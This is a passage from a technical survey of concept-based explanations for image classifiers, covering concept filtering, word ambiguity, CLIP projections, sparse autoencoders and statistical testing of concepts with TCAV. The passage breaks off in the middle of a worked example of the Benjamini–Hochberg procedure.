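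An analyst explaining a classifier needs to filter out class names, which the landscape study didn't do because it had no classes. Otherwise, the best explanation for the class "cat" may be the concept "cat". Without any filters, the three concepts with the largest weights for "automobile" were "cars", "car" and "a car". The model was almost as accurate with all the filters (86.26%) as with none (86.56%), so accuracy doesn't show whether a list of concepts makes a good explanation.

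Several of these filters are still in use, for instance in *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model* (2026). *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses filters for length and near-synonyms to reduce the average number of proposed concepts per class from 26 to 17. *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) adds a filter for general words such as "object" and "entity", which fit almost any picture.

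*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) lists unsuitable concepts that three methods failed to filter out when applied to photographs of birds. They include "loud, rasping voice" and "a Mohs hardness of 10", which is a property of diamonds. An image–text model may give a high score to a phrase about a bird's voice because such phrases accompany pictures of birds, so a high score does not prove that the phrase describes something visible.

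### Remedies for ambiguous words

One can give each meaning of an ambiguous word its own vector instead of discarding the word. Neelakantan and colleagues changed skip-gram so that each word has several sense vectors, three in the basic version. For each occurrence of "rock" in the text, the program averages the vectors of the surrounding words, finds the sense that has usually appeared in the most similar surroundings, and adjusts only that sense's vector. Another version adds a new sense whenever the surroundings are unlike those of every existing sense.

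This separated the senses of two of the words that failed in the landscape study. One sense of "rock" had the neighbours "basalt", "boulders" and "quartzite", and another had "indie" and "blues-rock". "Net" had a financial sense and a sporting one, although the sporting sense's neighbours, such as "ball" and "sideline", describe a game more than an object.

The measured gains are modest. On 2,003 pairs of words shown in sentences, the correlation with human similarity ratings rose from 65.2 for ordinary skip-gram to 69.3 (where 100 is perfect) when the program averaged over all the senses, weighted by how well each fit the sentence. When it had to choose a single sense for each word, the best correlation was 59.8, worse than ordinary skip-gram. An analyst who links a CAV to one sense vector must also choose a single sense. The senses are unlabelled, so someone must decide which "rock" belongs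 with Broden's pictures.

WordNet can help with that decision. Hascoet and colleagues compare a word's vector with the vectors of the broader and narrower concepts around each of its senses. The vector for "queen" had a similarity of 0.23 to the average of "aristocrat", "female" and "England", but −0.04 to "chessman", so they concluded that it represents the monarch. This test would probably have rejected "bush" from the 302 matches, because its vector should be far from those of words for plants. However, the test only detects bad matches, so the chess piece is still left without a word vector.

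Other researchers build a vector for each WordNet sense. *Predicting Semantic Relations using Global Graph Properties* (2018) tests a simple method, which averages the vectors of all the words that share the sense. In the earlier two-dimensional example, averaging "bush" (0.1, 0.9) with "shrub" (1, 0) gives (0.55, 0.45), which is closer to "shrub" (cosine similarity 0.77) than to "republicans" (0.63). The political meaning is weaker but still present. *A La Carte Embedding* (2018) instead builds the vectors from sentences in which people have marked the sense of each word. Using these vectors to identify a word's sense in a sentence worked better overall than always picking the most common sense, largely because of good results on nouns. But this method requires marked sentences for every sense.

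A short phrase or definition can also supply the missing context. Le Cacheux and colleagues tested this on zero-shot recognition of ImageNet classes. With GloVe vectors, accuracy was 14.5% using class names, 10.0% using the average vector of the words in each WordNet definition, and 16.9% using a mixture of the two. Adding the definition to the name therefore improved accuracy, but using the definition alone reduced it, probably because definitions contain many words that don't describe anything visible.

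More specific names also help image–text models. According to *Improving Zero-shot Generalization and Robustness of Multi-modal Models* (2022), CLIP classified most pictures of the class "balloon" as airships, and using the name "hot-air balloon" often corrected such errors. But choosing a more specific name requires knowing which meaning the pictures show. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) points out that "maillot" appears in the names of two ImageNet classes, which WordNet defines as dancers' tights and a woman's bathing suit. For a list as short as the 302 matched concepts, the easiest remedy may be for a person to read each word's nearest neighbours and remove the bad matches before computing the alignment.

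### Real concepts that screening removes

Every filter also removes some good concepts. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that theirs discarded "cigar" and "chess", which are visual concepts that their classifier had difficulty recognising. A cigar is small, and the activations they used summarise the whole photograph. Oikarinen and colleagues' test for whether a concept is present in the training images rejected "legs", although CIFAR-10's classes include horses, deer and dogs. They note that CLIP gives low scores to such low-resolution images, so the filter partly measured what CLIP could recognise.

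These losses matter because a target classifier may depend on a small or unusual detail, the kind an analyst is least likely to think of. If screening removes "cigar", no later test can reveal that the classifier uses cigars. Stricter thresholds make such removals more likely.

A low score can mean that there were too few pictures or that the network does not represent the concept. To find out which, an analyst can collect more pictures of the rejected concept, preferably close-ups, and retrain the concept classifier on the target classifier's activations. If accuracy improves, the concept should go back on the list. If accuracy stays low despite plenty of varied pictures, the layer being tested probably has no single direction for the concept, and a CAV would not test it reliably.

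## Choosing between word vectors and newer language models

With GloVe, an analyst cannot specify that "rock" means the stone. Newer language models accept whole phrases, so the analyst can add context. Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues describe the same change in zero-shot recognition in *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (2026). Researchers there first used hand-defined attributes, then word vectors such as GloVe, and later image–text models such as CLIP. The newer models handle more words and meanings, but they also bring in knowledge that the target classifier may not have.

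### How CLIP links pictures and phrases

CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, two networks that output vectors of the same length. OpenAI trained them together on 400 million captioned images. Each training step compares every picture in a batch with every caption, then adjusts both networks to make the vectors of matching pairs more similar and those of mismatched pairs less similar. After training, the vectors for photographs of zebras tend to be closer to the vector for "a photo of a zebra" than to those for other phrases. One can therefore classify a photograph without labelled examples by writing a phrase for each class and choosing the one whose vector is closest to the photograph's.

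The vector for a phrase depends on all its words. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* gives an example from a system built on CLIP. For the query "Give me a crane", the most related concepts included "heavy equipment" and "forklift". When the query specified the animal, they included "wildlife" and "wild animals", and the system retrieved a picture of the bird. (One of the three concepts that contributed most to this match was "lobster", so the explanation was less accurate than the retrieval.) GloVe's vector for "crane" would have been the same in both queries.

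Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023) report in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment* that CLIP's text encoder gives unequal weight to the words in a combined query and often ignores negations. "No snow" would therefore be a poor candidate concept. To find skis without snow or people, Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues scored pictures for "skis", "snow" and "human" separately, then kept those with a high score for skis and low scores for the other two.

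### Projecting activations into CLIP's space

An analyst can't compare CLIP's vectors directly with a target classifier's activations, because the two networks use different spaces. One solution is to train a projection that maps the classifier's activation for each training picture to CLIP's vector for the same picture. Unlike LaViSE, which needs a labelled probe dataset, this method needs only pictures, because CLIP provides the link to words.

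In *Grounding Counterfactual Explanation of Image Classifiers to Textual Concept Space*, Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023) developed CounTEX, a method of this kind. They wanted to avoid CAVs learned from hand-collected images, which they had found unstable. Two random sets of 30 images for "stripe" gave CAVs with a cosine similarity of only 0.73. Image collections can also mix up concepts, since most pictures of grass are green. An earlier method, CCE, gave "grass" a large weight in explaining the classification of a green apple, although the picture contained no grass.

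CounTEX computes a concept's direction from two phrases. For stripes, it subtracts CLIP's vector for "a photo of object" from CLIP's vector for "a photo of striped object", which removes most of what the two phrases share. If the vectors were (0.8, 0.6) for the first phrase and (0.6, 0.8) for the second, the difference would be (−0.2, 0.2), or (−0.71, 0.71) when scaled to length 1. The wording depends on the type of concept, so a material goes into "a photo of object made of" and a scene into "a photo of object on".

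The explanation shows how much of each concept one would have to add or remove to change the classifier's prediction to another class. CounTEX finds these amounts in four steps:

1. A projector turns the photograph's activation into a CLIP vector.
2. The program adds a weighted sum of concept directions to this vector.
3. An inverse projector turns the result back into an activation, which goes through the rest of the target classifier.
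4. The program adjusts the weights until the classifier predicts the chosen class. Penalties discourage large changes and the use of many concepts.

The two projectors are small networks with three hidden layers. Kim, Oh and colleagues trained them on ImageNet photographs without using the labels, and penalized changes to activations that were projected into CLIP's space and back. They measured error as the squared distance between the output and the correct vector, divided by the correct vector's squared length. For ResNet50, this error was 0.22 for the projector and 0.23 for the inverse projector. Two photographs of the same class differed by 0.68 and 0.77 on the same scale. The projections are therefore fairly accurate, but if they lose a detail that the classifier uses, the explanation can't include it.

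The researchers tested the explanations on two collections of animal photographs that list the attributes of each class. If the prediction changes from "zebra" to "polar bear", attributes that only polar bears have should get higher weights than those that only zebras have. They measured this with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attribute of the new class ranks above one of the old class. For ResNet50, CounTEX scored 0.73 on both collections, while CCE scored 0.58 and 0.68 (guessing would give 0.5).

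However, the test compares the explanations with a human description of the animals, not with the classifier's computation. If a network recognised zebras by the savannah behind them, a correct explanation would score badly.

Moayeri and colleagues used a simpler projection, a single linear layer trained on ImageNet photographs. They chose it because a more flexible mapping could change the meaning of the activations. Their tests suggest that the layer adds little knowledge of its own. Networks trained only on ImageNet could name some colours and textures through the projection, and most of them recognised colours better than CLIP did. But most were barely better than chance at naming handwritten digits, and well below CLIP. If the layer had simply supplied CLIP's knowledge, they should have done better on digits. (The layer also had few pictures of digits to learn from, so the result is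 not conclusive.)

They also used the projection to build a concept bottleneck model. The model used CLIP's vectors for 28 attribute names instead of attribute labels and was right 93.8% of the time, compared with 94.5% for a linear classifier that received the true attribute labels.

*CE-FAM* (Kuroki and Yamasaki, 2025), a more recent method, also shows where in the picture each concept appears. It averages the activation maps from several stages of the target classifier, joins the averages into one long vector, and trains a small network to turn that vector into CLIP's image vector. Including earlier stages helps with simple properties that the last stage may no longer represent. A concept's score is the dot product of the network's output and CLIP's vector for a phrase such as "a photo of stripes". To locate the concept, the method calculates how much each activation map affects this score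 and adds the maps together, weighted by their effect.

CE-FAM then estimates how much the concept contributes to a class. It takes the channels that matter most to the concept's score, for example the top 20, replaces their values one by one with an average value, and records how far the class score falls. Unlike a similarity score, this estimate uses the target classifier's own output. But if a channel responds to more than one concept, such as fish and water, its effect will count towards each.

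Kuroki and Yamasaki compared the highlighted regions with Broden's outlines. They counted a hit when a region scored above 0.5, on a scale where a random region scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. For ResNet50, the hit rates were:

| Method | Best of four candidate regions | Top-ranked region only |
|---|---|---|
| CE-FAM | 24.7% | 14.9% |
| CLIP-Dissect | 19.9% | 10.5% |
| WWW | 11.4% | 4.8% |

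CLIP-Dissect and WWW assign concepts to single channels. CE-FAM did better overall, but it still missed most concepts, and its hit rate for colours was 11.4%, compared with 27.0% for CLIP-Dissect. Replacing CLIP with SigLIP, a stronger image–text model, raised CE-FAM's hit rate from 24.7% to 29.5% on the same target classifier. A low score can therefore reflect a weakness in the image–text model rather than a concept the classifier fails to represent. Kuroki and Yamasaki add that CLIP tends to favour prominent features over fine detail, and that a very large list of concepts introduces noise.

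All these projections learn to predict CLIP's vector from any information in the activation, whether or not the classifier uses it. If huskies usually appear in snow, a projection could predict "snow" from the shape of the dog. The linear layer can learn fewer such rules than the larger networks, but it can still learn some.

### Translating class names into class weights

An analyst can also link words to a classifier without CLIP or any pictures. A classifier's last layer has a weight vector for each class, and the class score is essentially the dot product of this vector and the image's activation. The class weights and the activations therefore share a space. Since each class also has a name, an ImageNet classifier provides 1,000 matched pairs of words and vectors, more than three times the 302 in the landscape study.

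Sammani and Deligiannis (2025), in *Zero-Shot Natural Language Explanations*, use these pairs to train a small two-layer network. For each class, a text encoder trained only on text turns a phrase such as "an image of a tench" into a vector. The small network learns to turn that vector into the classifier's weights for "tench", with the loss

loss = sum over all classes of (1 − cos(ŵ, w))

where ŵ is the network's output and w is the real weight vector. Training takes about ten seconds. The network can then place any other phrase in the classifier's space, and the analyst can compare the phrase with the activation of any photograph.

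With so few training examples, the network could easily memorise them. To prevent this, Sammani and Deligiannis randomly remove part of the input during training and let the network learn to scale down parts of its output. They trained the mapping on 900 ImageNet classes and tested it on the other 100. For ResNet50, the two techniques raised first-guess accuracy on those 100 classes from 5.9% to 33.3%.

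The researchers applied the method to 38 classifiers, and the results varied greatly. The table shows four of the classifiers' accuracy on photographs of new classes.

| Target classifier | All 1,000 classes as candidates | Only the 100 new classes |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 33.3% | 50.9% |
| DINOv2-B | 21.5% | 43.5% |
| BEiT-L/16 | 10.8% | 54.1% |
| ViT-B/32 | 2.7% | 33.5% |

Random guessing would give 0.1% and 1%, so the mapping placed new words sensibly for all four. But when the names it was trained on were also candidates, they usually ranked above the new words, as in DeViSE. For a classifier like ViT-B/32, an analyst should compare new words only with each other.

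To find concepts, the researchers ranked phrases written by the language model GPT-3.5 by their similarity to a photograph's activation. For a photograph of a great white shark, the top-ranked phrases for ResNet50 included "large, triangular fins" and "an underwater scene". For a tench, a freshwater fish, the top-ranked phrase for BEiT-L/16 was "10 legs". Sammani and Deligiannis suggest that the network processes the fins in separate patches, which resemble legs. An error in the mapping could also explain this result, and they did not test which explanation is right.

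They report that adding the 15 best phrases to the class name raised ResNet50's accuracy with the translated weights from 63.4% to 73.7%, which they take as evidence that the concepts are faithful. But the method selected those phrases for their similarity to the activations, so adding them should bring the translated weights closer to the activations even if the classifier does not use the concepts.

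The method can also use GPT-2, a small language model, to generate whole sentences. At each word, GPT-2 produces 512 possible continuations, and the program raises the probability of those whose translated vectors are closest to the photograph's activation. For a photograph of a leatherback turtle that the classifier had labelled "volcano", the resulting sentence mentioned fire and a bright red glow, which suggests that the picture's colour caused the error.

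The program writes 20 sentences for each photograph and keeps the one that CLIP scores as the best match. This favours sentences that describe the photograph well, whether or not they reflect what the classifier computed. It also affects the evaluation, which uses the same CLIP measure. The sentences for ResNet50 scored 30.6, compared with about 28.5 for systems trained on human explanations. When the researchers instead generated images from the sentences and compared the classifier's activations, the method scored no better than the best of those systems.

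A text encoder also doesn't remove ambiguity. For a photograph of a crane, the method produced obscene language, because a word for a male bird is also slang. The training phrases contain only the class name, so "an image of a crane" doesn't indicate which meaning the pictures show.

### Discovering directions before naming them

The methods above start with words and look for them in the classifier. Other methods first find recurring directions in the activations and then name them. ACE took this approach, but people had to supply the names. *Discover-then-Name* (Rao, Mahajan and colleagues, 2024) automates both steps for CLIP's image encoder.

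They find directions with a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild each activation from a small number of parts. Its hidden layer has many more units than the activation has entries, and each unit has a dictionary vector. The output is the sum of these vectors, each multiplied by its unit's strength. Training minimises

loss = squared reconstruction error + λ × sum of the unit strengths

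where λ is a weight that determines how much the program favours using few units.

Suppose an activation is (1.6, 0.8) and three units have the dictionary vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The program could rebuild the activation exactly as 1.6 × (1, 0) + 0.8 × (0, 1), with a total strength of 2.4, or as 1 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8), with a total strength of 2. Training favours the second because its total strength is lower. Keeping a separate unit for (0.6, 0.8) is therefore worthwhile if many activations contain it as a part. Ideally, such parts correspond to concepts, but the loss does not guarantee this.

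To name a unit, the program compares its dictionary vector with CLIP's vectors for the 20,000 most frequent English words and chooses the word with the highest cosine similarity. (The paper's formula has a minimum where it should have a maximum, but the intention is clear from the text.) The autoencoder learned from the images in CC3M, a captioned image collection, without using the captions.

The vocabulary affects only the names, so a missing word does not prevent the program from finding a direction, but it can make the direction's name misleading. The program named two units "bridges", although one responded to arch bridges and the other to suspension bridges. When Rao and colleagues added those two phrases to the vocabulary, the program assigned them correctly. When they removed the word "bridges", the names became "prague" and "lisbon". An analyst who saw only these names might conclude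 that the network recognises cities.

In a user study, people found the images for a unit more consistent when the unit's dictionary vector was close to its assigned word. The images for units with low similarity often had no clear common theme, so an analyst can treat low similarity as a warning and leave those units unnamed.

Rao and colleagues then trained linear classifiers on the named units to build concept bottleneck models. With CLIP's ResNet-50 encoder, accuracy on ImageNet was 72.9%, compared with 73.3% for a linear classifier on the original activations. On Places365, accuracy was 53.5%, compared with 53.4%. The units therefore retain nearly all the information these tasks need, although the researchers had not chosen them for either task. These results do not show that the names are right, because accuracy would be the same with different names.

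A test on bird photographs gives some evidence that the names are accurate enough to separate birds from backgrounds. In the training pictures, land birds always appeared on land and water birds on water, so a model could use the background instead of the bird. *Discover-then-Name* reports that keeping only the bird-related concepts raised accuracy on mixed test pictures from 82.8% to 89.4%, and that removing them lowered it to 60.8%.

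This naming method works directly only for CLIP, because the dictionary vectors must be in the same space as CLIP's text vectors. In *Exploiting Text-Image Latent Spaces for the Description of Visual Concepts*, Schmalwasser, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2024) extend the idea to other classifiers. They discover CAVs in the target classifier, collect the 100 images that best match each one, and use CLIP to find words that fit those images.

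They recommend showing CLIP only the part of each image that produced the strongest response. An early layer computes each value from a small area of the image, so the whole image can suggest the wrong concept. For one CAV from an early part of ResNet50, whole images gave the name "underwater" and the cropped parts gave "blue". For another, whole images gave "insects" and the crops gave "verde", Spanish for "green". The names from the crops are more plausible, because an early layer is unlikely to recognise insects.

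To check the names against known answers, the researchers took one CAV for each of the ten classes in CIFAR-10. The top name fitted nine of the classes, but for "frog" it was "mating", with "frog" fifth in the list. The list for "dog" included "pundit". These are whole object classes that CLIP recognises well, so names for less familiar concepts may be worse.

Several newer methods keep the sparse autoencoder but change how they locate or name concepts. *CFM (2026)* applies the autoencoder to each patch of an image instead of a summary of the whole image, which shows where a concept appears. It still uses CLIP's text encoder to name the concepts. *ConceptScope (2025)* also works with patches from CLIP. It uses an autoencoder trained on ImageNet and interprets each unit from the images and regions that activate it most.

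Others use a generative language model, which can write a description instead of choosing one from a list. According to *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models (2026)*, the hidden layer can have more than 100,000 units, too many for people to name, and the most common approach is to ask a language model what the examples that activate a unit most strongly have in common. *Concepts from Representations (2026)* also uses a language model to score the resulting concepts, and removes those that are not visible, do not distinguish the classes, or describe the background. This filtering is sensible when building a new classifier, but someone explaining an existing one should keep the background concepts, because the analyst needs to find "field" if the network recognises rhinoceroses by the field they stand in.

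### Asking a language model for a concept list

A generative language model can also propose concepts before anyone examines the classifier. The analyst gives it a class name and asks which visual features help recognise the class, as Oikarinen and colleagues did with GPT-3. The answers are usually phrases, such as "a long tail", that GloVe's vocabulary doesn't contain. Ozdemir and colleagues reuse these GPT-3 lists, which have 4,751 concepts for ImageNet, 2,544 for Places365, 892 for CIFAR-100 and 370 for a collection of 200 bird species.

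Their method, EZPC, uses the lists to explain CLIP's own predictions. It starts with CLIP's vectors for the concept phrases and adjusts them slightly during training. It then scores both the image and the class name for every concept, multiplies the two scores, and adds up the products. If an image scores 0.5 for "feathers" and the class "robin" scores 0.6, feathers contribute 0.3 to the total for "robin". The contributions add up exactly to EZPC's class score, so they fully account for EZPC's own prediction.

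But EZPC does not always make the same prediction as CLIP. Ozdemir and colleagues measured accuracy on classes used in training and on new classes, then combined the two with a mean that penalises imbalance. On ImageNet, EZPC scored 0.481 and CLIP 0.530. The gap was much smaller on a 100-class subset, where EZPC scored 0.682 and CLIP 0.693.

A setting in EZPC controls how strongly training favours agreement with CLIP over keeping the concept vectors near their starting points. Raising it from 1 to 100 on the smaller dataset increased accuracy on the training classes only slightly, from 67.5% to 68.0%, but introduced unrelated concepts into the explanations. Two versions with almost the same accuracy can therefore give quite different explanations.

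*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* shows how much the choice of vocabulary matters. With a general list of 15,000 concepts and no training on the target datasets, its model classified 66.1% of ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 75.3% for CLIP. On bird species, it reached only 36.3% to CLIP's 62.3%, probably in part because the list lacks the details that distinguish similar birds. When the model used lists that GPT-3.5 wrote for each dataset and was trained on that dataset's images, it reached 81.9% on ImageNet and 75.0% on birds.

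High accuracy can also be misleading if a concept bottleneck model has many concepts. The paper points out that such a model can be accurate even when its concept scores are random combinations of the activation's entries. Suppose an activation is (3, 1), and a program names the random directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) "wings" and "fur". The scores are 3 + 1 = 4 and 3 − 1 = 2. Half their sum is 3 and half their difference is 1, so the next layer can recover the activation and classify the image as before, even though the names are meaningless.

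One remedy is to let only a few concepts contribute to each prediction. The paper reports that, with a limit of five concepts, its own model reaches 70.5% accuracy on ImageNet and Oikarinen and colleagues' model reaches 52.9%. Oikarinen and colleagues' model had reached 67.5% without this limit in Rao and colleagues' comparison, so much of its accuracy seems to have depended on combining many concepts.

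These models are also new classifiers, so when someone builds one on a target classifier's activations, the explanation describes the new model's decisions, which may differ from the target's.

The main weakness of a written list for concept discovery is that it describes the class instead of the classifier. A language model asked how to recognise basketball might not mention the jerseys that Ghorbani and colleagues found by examining activations. The analyst can reduce this problem by also asking about typical backgrounds, clothing and camera angles, or by having the model describe the pictures that the classifier gets wrong. Many of the published results come from GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which are several generations old. Newer models may write better lists, but they still have no information about a particular classifier unless someone supplies it.

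### What an analyst gives up by leaving GloVe

GloVe has one advantage over the newer models: its vectors come from counts of how often words occur near each other. If the vectors for "net" and "profits" are close, an analyst with the training text can count how often the two words share neighbours and read the sentences. CLIP's vectors depend on millions of learned parameters and on captioned images that OpenAI has not released. With a generative language model, a different prompt may also produce a different list of words. This matters less if the analyst tests every proposed word on the target classifier, because the language model then only supplies suggestions.

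Discovering directions first is the best way to find unexpected concepts, since it doesn't depend on anyone thinking of the right word. Projecting into CLIP's space, preferably with a linear layer, is convenient for checking many phrases on one classifier. The class-name mapping needs the fewest resources, but the analyst should first hold out some classes to see whether it works for the network. GloVe is still reasonable when people need to inspect the source of each suggestion, provided that someone removes the ambiguous matches.

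| | GloVe | CLIP | Generative language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polysemy | One vector for all meanings of a word | Extra words in the phrase can select a meaning | Context in the prompt can select a meaning |
| Phrases | None, except by averaging word vectors | Accepts phrases, but often ignores negation | Write phrases and full descriptions |
| Vocabulary | 400,000 words in the version used for the landscape study | Any short text, but the analyst must supply the candidates | No fixed list |
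| Data needed to link it to a classifier | A few hundred matched concepts, or a labelled probe dataset | Unlabelled pictures | Class names or example pictures, and usually an image–text model to score the phrases |
| Traceability to a source text | Word counts that one can check in the training text | Very limited, because the training captions are unpublished | Very limited, and the output can change with the prompt |

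## Testing whether the classifier uses a proposed concept

Whichever model proposes a word, the word remains a candidate until the analyst has tested it on the target classifier. Suppose the candidate is "snow" and the class is "husky". The analyst has three separate questions to answer:

- Fit: do the photographs behind the proposal actually show snow?
- Presence: do the classifier's activations separate photographs with snow from photographs without it?
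- Dependence: would the "husky" score change if the information about snow changed?

A word can pass the first two tests and fail the third. If most of the huskies stand in snow, the word "snow" fits the photographs, and a CAV may detect snow in them accurately, but the classifier may still recognise the dogs by their faces. Only the third test, dependence, measures faithfulness. The photographs that the landscape researchers inspected and the human ratings of LaViSE's words are evidence of fit.

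### Whether the word fits the images

The obvious way to test whether a word fits the photographs is to ask people, but the result depends on how generously they judge. When Yang and colleagues used LaViSE to describe the filters of a ResNet-50 layer, recall with five words was 0.583 when people judged the words and 0.226 when the words were automatically compared with the dataset's labels. Yang and colleagues explain that people also accept synonyms. People may also accept a word that is too general, such as "dog" for photographs of golden retrievers.

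Counterexamples make the test stricter. Hoang, Vu and Thai (2024), in *LLM-assisted Concept Discovery*, generate them automatically to check a word that a language model has proposed for a neuron:

1. A language model names a broader category for the concept and five other members of that category. For "golden retriever", these could be other breeds of dog.
2. The language model writes pairs of captions, one with the concept and without the sibling, and one the other way round.
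3. An image generator turns the captions into 50 examples and 50 counterexamples.
4. The program runs all the images through the network and compares the neuron's activation for every example with its activation for every counterexample.

The score is

s = pairs in which the example has the higher activation / all pairs

Suppose three examples have activations of 5, 4 and 2, and three counterexamples have activations of 3, 1 and 1. The example has the higher activation in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the score is 0.89. A neuron whose activation was unrelated to the concept would score about 0.5. A neuron described as "NFL team merchandise" scored 0.984, meaning the example had the higher activation in 2,460 of the 2,500 pairs. The counterexamples included clothing for tennis teams, so the neuron was not just responding to sportswear in general. An analyst can test a candidate word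 the same way, using the word's concept score in place of the neuron's activation.

The siblings matter because random counterexamples make the test too easy. If a neuron responds to golden retrievers and, a little, to all dogs, the wrong label "corgi" could still get a high score against pictures of cats and horses. But the language model sometimes produced bad siblings. For "red sedans" it tended to give the category "cars" instead of sedans of a particular colour, and for "lines" it could give "rectangles", which contain lines. Someone should look at the generated pictures before trusting the score.

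A good fit can still be misleading. Hoang and colleagues also described the first 100 output neurons of an ImageNet ResNet50, whose correct meanings are known because each neuron represents one class. For the fish "tench", the description was "people holding fish", presumably because anglers pose with their catch. The test of fit doesn't show whether the neuron responds to people holding fish or whether the description only matches the photographs with the highest scores.

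Replacing the human raters with CLIP is risky. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) compared CLIP's scores for images with and without a concept on three datasets and found failure rates of 40–50%. CLIP often gave the higher score to images without the concept, perhaps because the concept usually appears with the class in those images. For example, it might give a photograph of a husky on grass a high score for "snow".

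### Whether the activations contain the concept

To test whether a concept is present, the analyst collects pictures of it, trains a CAV on some of them and measures its accuracy on the rest. Accuracy on the training pictures is not evidence that the concept is present, because with 30 concept images, 30 counter-images and 2,048 numbers per activation, a flat boundary can almost always separate the two sets perfectly, even if the images are assigned to the sets at random. Kim and colleagues therefore used a held-out set a third of the size of the training set. CAVs for simple concepts such as colours had high accuracy throughout the network, while accuracy for objects and people rose in later layers.

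The counter-images determine what a high accuracy means. If the concept images show huskies in snow and the counter-images are random, the CAV may detect dogs rather than snow. Kim and colleagues suggest relative CAVs, which separate one concept from related ones, such as stripes from dots and meshes. For "snow", useful counter-images would include clouds, sand and huskies indoors.

An accurate result may also depend little on what the network has learned. To check this, Yang and colleagues applied LaViSE to an untrained copy of the network with random weights. Recall fell from 0.226 to 0.009 with five words and from 0.373 to 0.034 with 20 words. LaViSE's explainer therefore needs useful activations to produce the right words. It could still add a few associated words of its own, such as "referee" for a picture of a football.

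The same control works for a CAV. An untrained network still passes on some information about colour and brightness, which may be enough to detect large white areas. If a CAV for "snow" is just as accurate in an untrained copy of the classifier, its accuracy is no evidence that the classifier learned anything about snow.

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) propose that a concept should also be easier to learn than the class it explains. If beds are harder for a network to recognise than bedrooms, they argue, the network probably doesn't recognise bedrooms by first detecting beds. They trained linear classifiers on a ResNet18's activations and measured average precision, adjusted so that common and rare labels were comparable. The median was 7.6% for Broden's concepts and 37.5% for the scene classes of Places365. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%,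 and the five most important concepts in its explanation all scored lower, from "toilet" (39.9%) to "screen door" (9.6%).

This requirement seems too strict a rule for rejecting words. A classifier can combine several unreliable clues into a reliable decision, so each clue may be harder to detect than the class. But when a concept is much harder to learn than the class, as "screen door" is, there is good reason to doubt that the classifier uses it.

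One CAV at one layer is also weak evidence. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) shows that CAVs for the same concept can be inconsistent across layers, mix in related concepts and depend on where in the picture the concept appears. If every training picture has snow along the bottom edge, the CAV may miss snow on a mountain top. The analyst should vary the concept's position in the training pictures and repeat the test at several layers.

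### The TCAV score

To measure dependence, Kim and colleagues calculate how the class score changes when an activation moves a tiny distance in the direction of the CAV. For a photograph x, this sensitivity is

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

where f(x) is the photograph's activation at the chosen layer, h is the rest of the network's calculation of the class score, and v is the CAV scaled to length 1. The gradient ∇h lists how fast the class score rises as each entry of the activation increases.

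The CAV for "beach" in the earlier two-neuron example is (0.71, 0.71) when scaled to length 1. If the gradient for one photograph is (3, −1), the sensitivity is 3 × 0.71 − 1 × 0.71, or about 1.4, so moving towards "beach" raises the class score. If the gradient for another photograph is (−2, 1), the sensitivity is about −0.7, so the same movement lowers the score.

The TCAV score is the share of the class's photographs with a positive sensitivity:

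TCAV = photographs of the class with S(x) > 0 / all photographs of the class

If 80 of 100 husky photographs have a positive sensitivity to "snow", the score is 0.80. This means that a small step towards "snow" would raise the "husky" score in 80 of the photographs, not that the classifier recognises 80% of huskies by the snow.

The TCAV score doesn't depend on the size of the sensitivities. If the sensitivity were 0.001 in those 80 photographs and −5 in the other 20, the score would still be 0.80, although the average sensitivity would be about −1. The analyst should therefore report the average as well.

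The TCAV score is also uninformative at the last layer before the class scores, such as ResNet50's layer of 2,048 numbers. Each class score is a fixed weighted sum of that layer's entries, so the gradient, and therefore the sensitivity, is the same for every photograph. The TCAV score can then only be 0 or 1. An analyst who has linked words to this layer can use the sensitivity itself, or train a CAV at an earlier layer.

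Kim and colleagues tested the TCAV score on the networks they had trained on captioned pictures. All four networks recognised cabs mainly by the picture, and in each the TCAV score was higher for the picture than for the caption. For cucumbers, the networks trained with less reliable captions relied more on the picture, and their TCAV scores for the picture were also higher. The test covered few classes and very distinct concepts, but the correct answers were known, which is rare in this field.

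One test used a network that grades diabetic eye disease on a five-point scale. The score for a type of aneurysm was relatively high for the mild grade, although doctors associate this sign with a more serious grade. The network often mistook mild cases for moderate ones, so the score suggested a plausible cause of this known error.

### Comparing the score with chance

A CAV trained on random images can also get a high TCAV score by chance. Kim and colleagues therefore train the CAV many times, typically 500, against different random images. They then use a two-sided t-test to check whether the average TCAV score differs from 0.5, with a stricter threshold to allow for two comparisons. In one layer, "dotted" had a high score for "zebra" but failed this test.

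With 500 runs, however, even a trivial difference can be statistically significant. If the scores average 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the average is about 4.5 standard errors from 0.5. That is highly significant, even though a concept that raises the class score in 52% of photographs explains very little.

Comparing the candidate's score with those of random CAVs is more informative than comparing it with 0.5, because random CAVs do not always score around 0.5. The analyst trains, say, 1,000 CAVs on random sets of images and counts how many score at least as high as the candidate. If "snow" scores 0.80 and 30 random CAVs score at least that high, its p-value is 0.03. For a concept that may lower the class score, the analyst counts the random CAVs that score at least as low.

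Testing many words requires a further correction. The landscape study's word list had 2,548 entries, so if none of them mattered and an analyst tested each at the 5% level, about 127 would pass by chance. In *Discovering Concepts in Learned Representations using Statistical Inference and Interactive Visualization*, Janik and Sankaran (2022) compare this to genetics, where researchers test thousands of genes for a link to a disease and expect almost all of them to be irrelevant.

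They recommend the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false discoveries among the accepted candidates. The analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the j-th one with j × 0.05 / J, where J is the number of words tested. Here is an invented example with five words:

| Word | p-value | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| snow | 0.004 | 0.01 |
| sled | 0.022 | 0.02 |
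| harness | 0.027 | 0.03 |
| forest | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| sofa | 0.60 | 0.05 |

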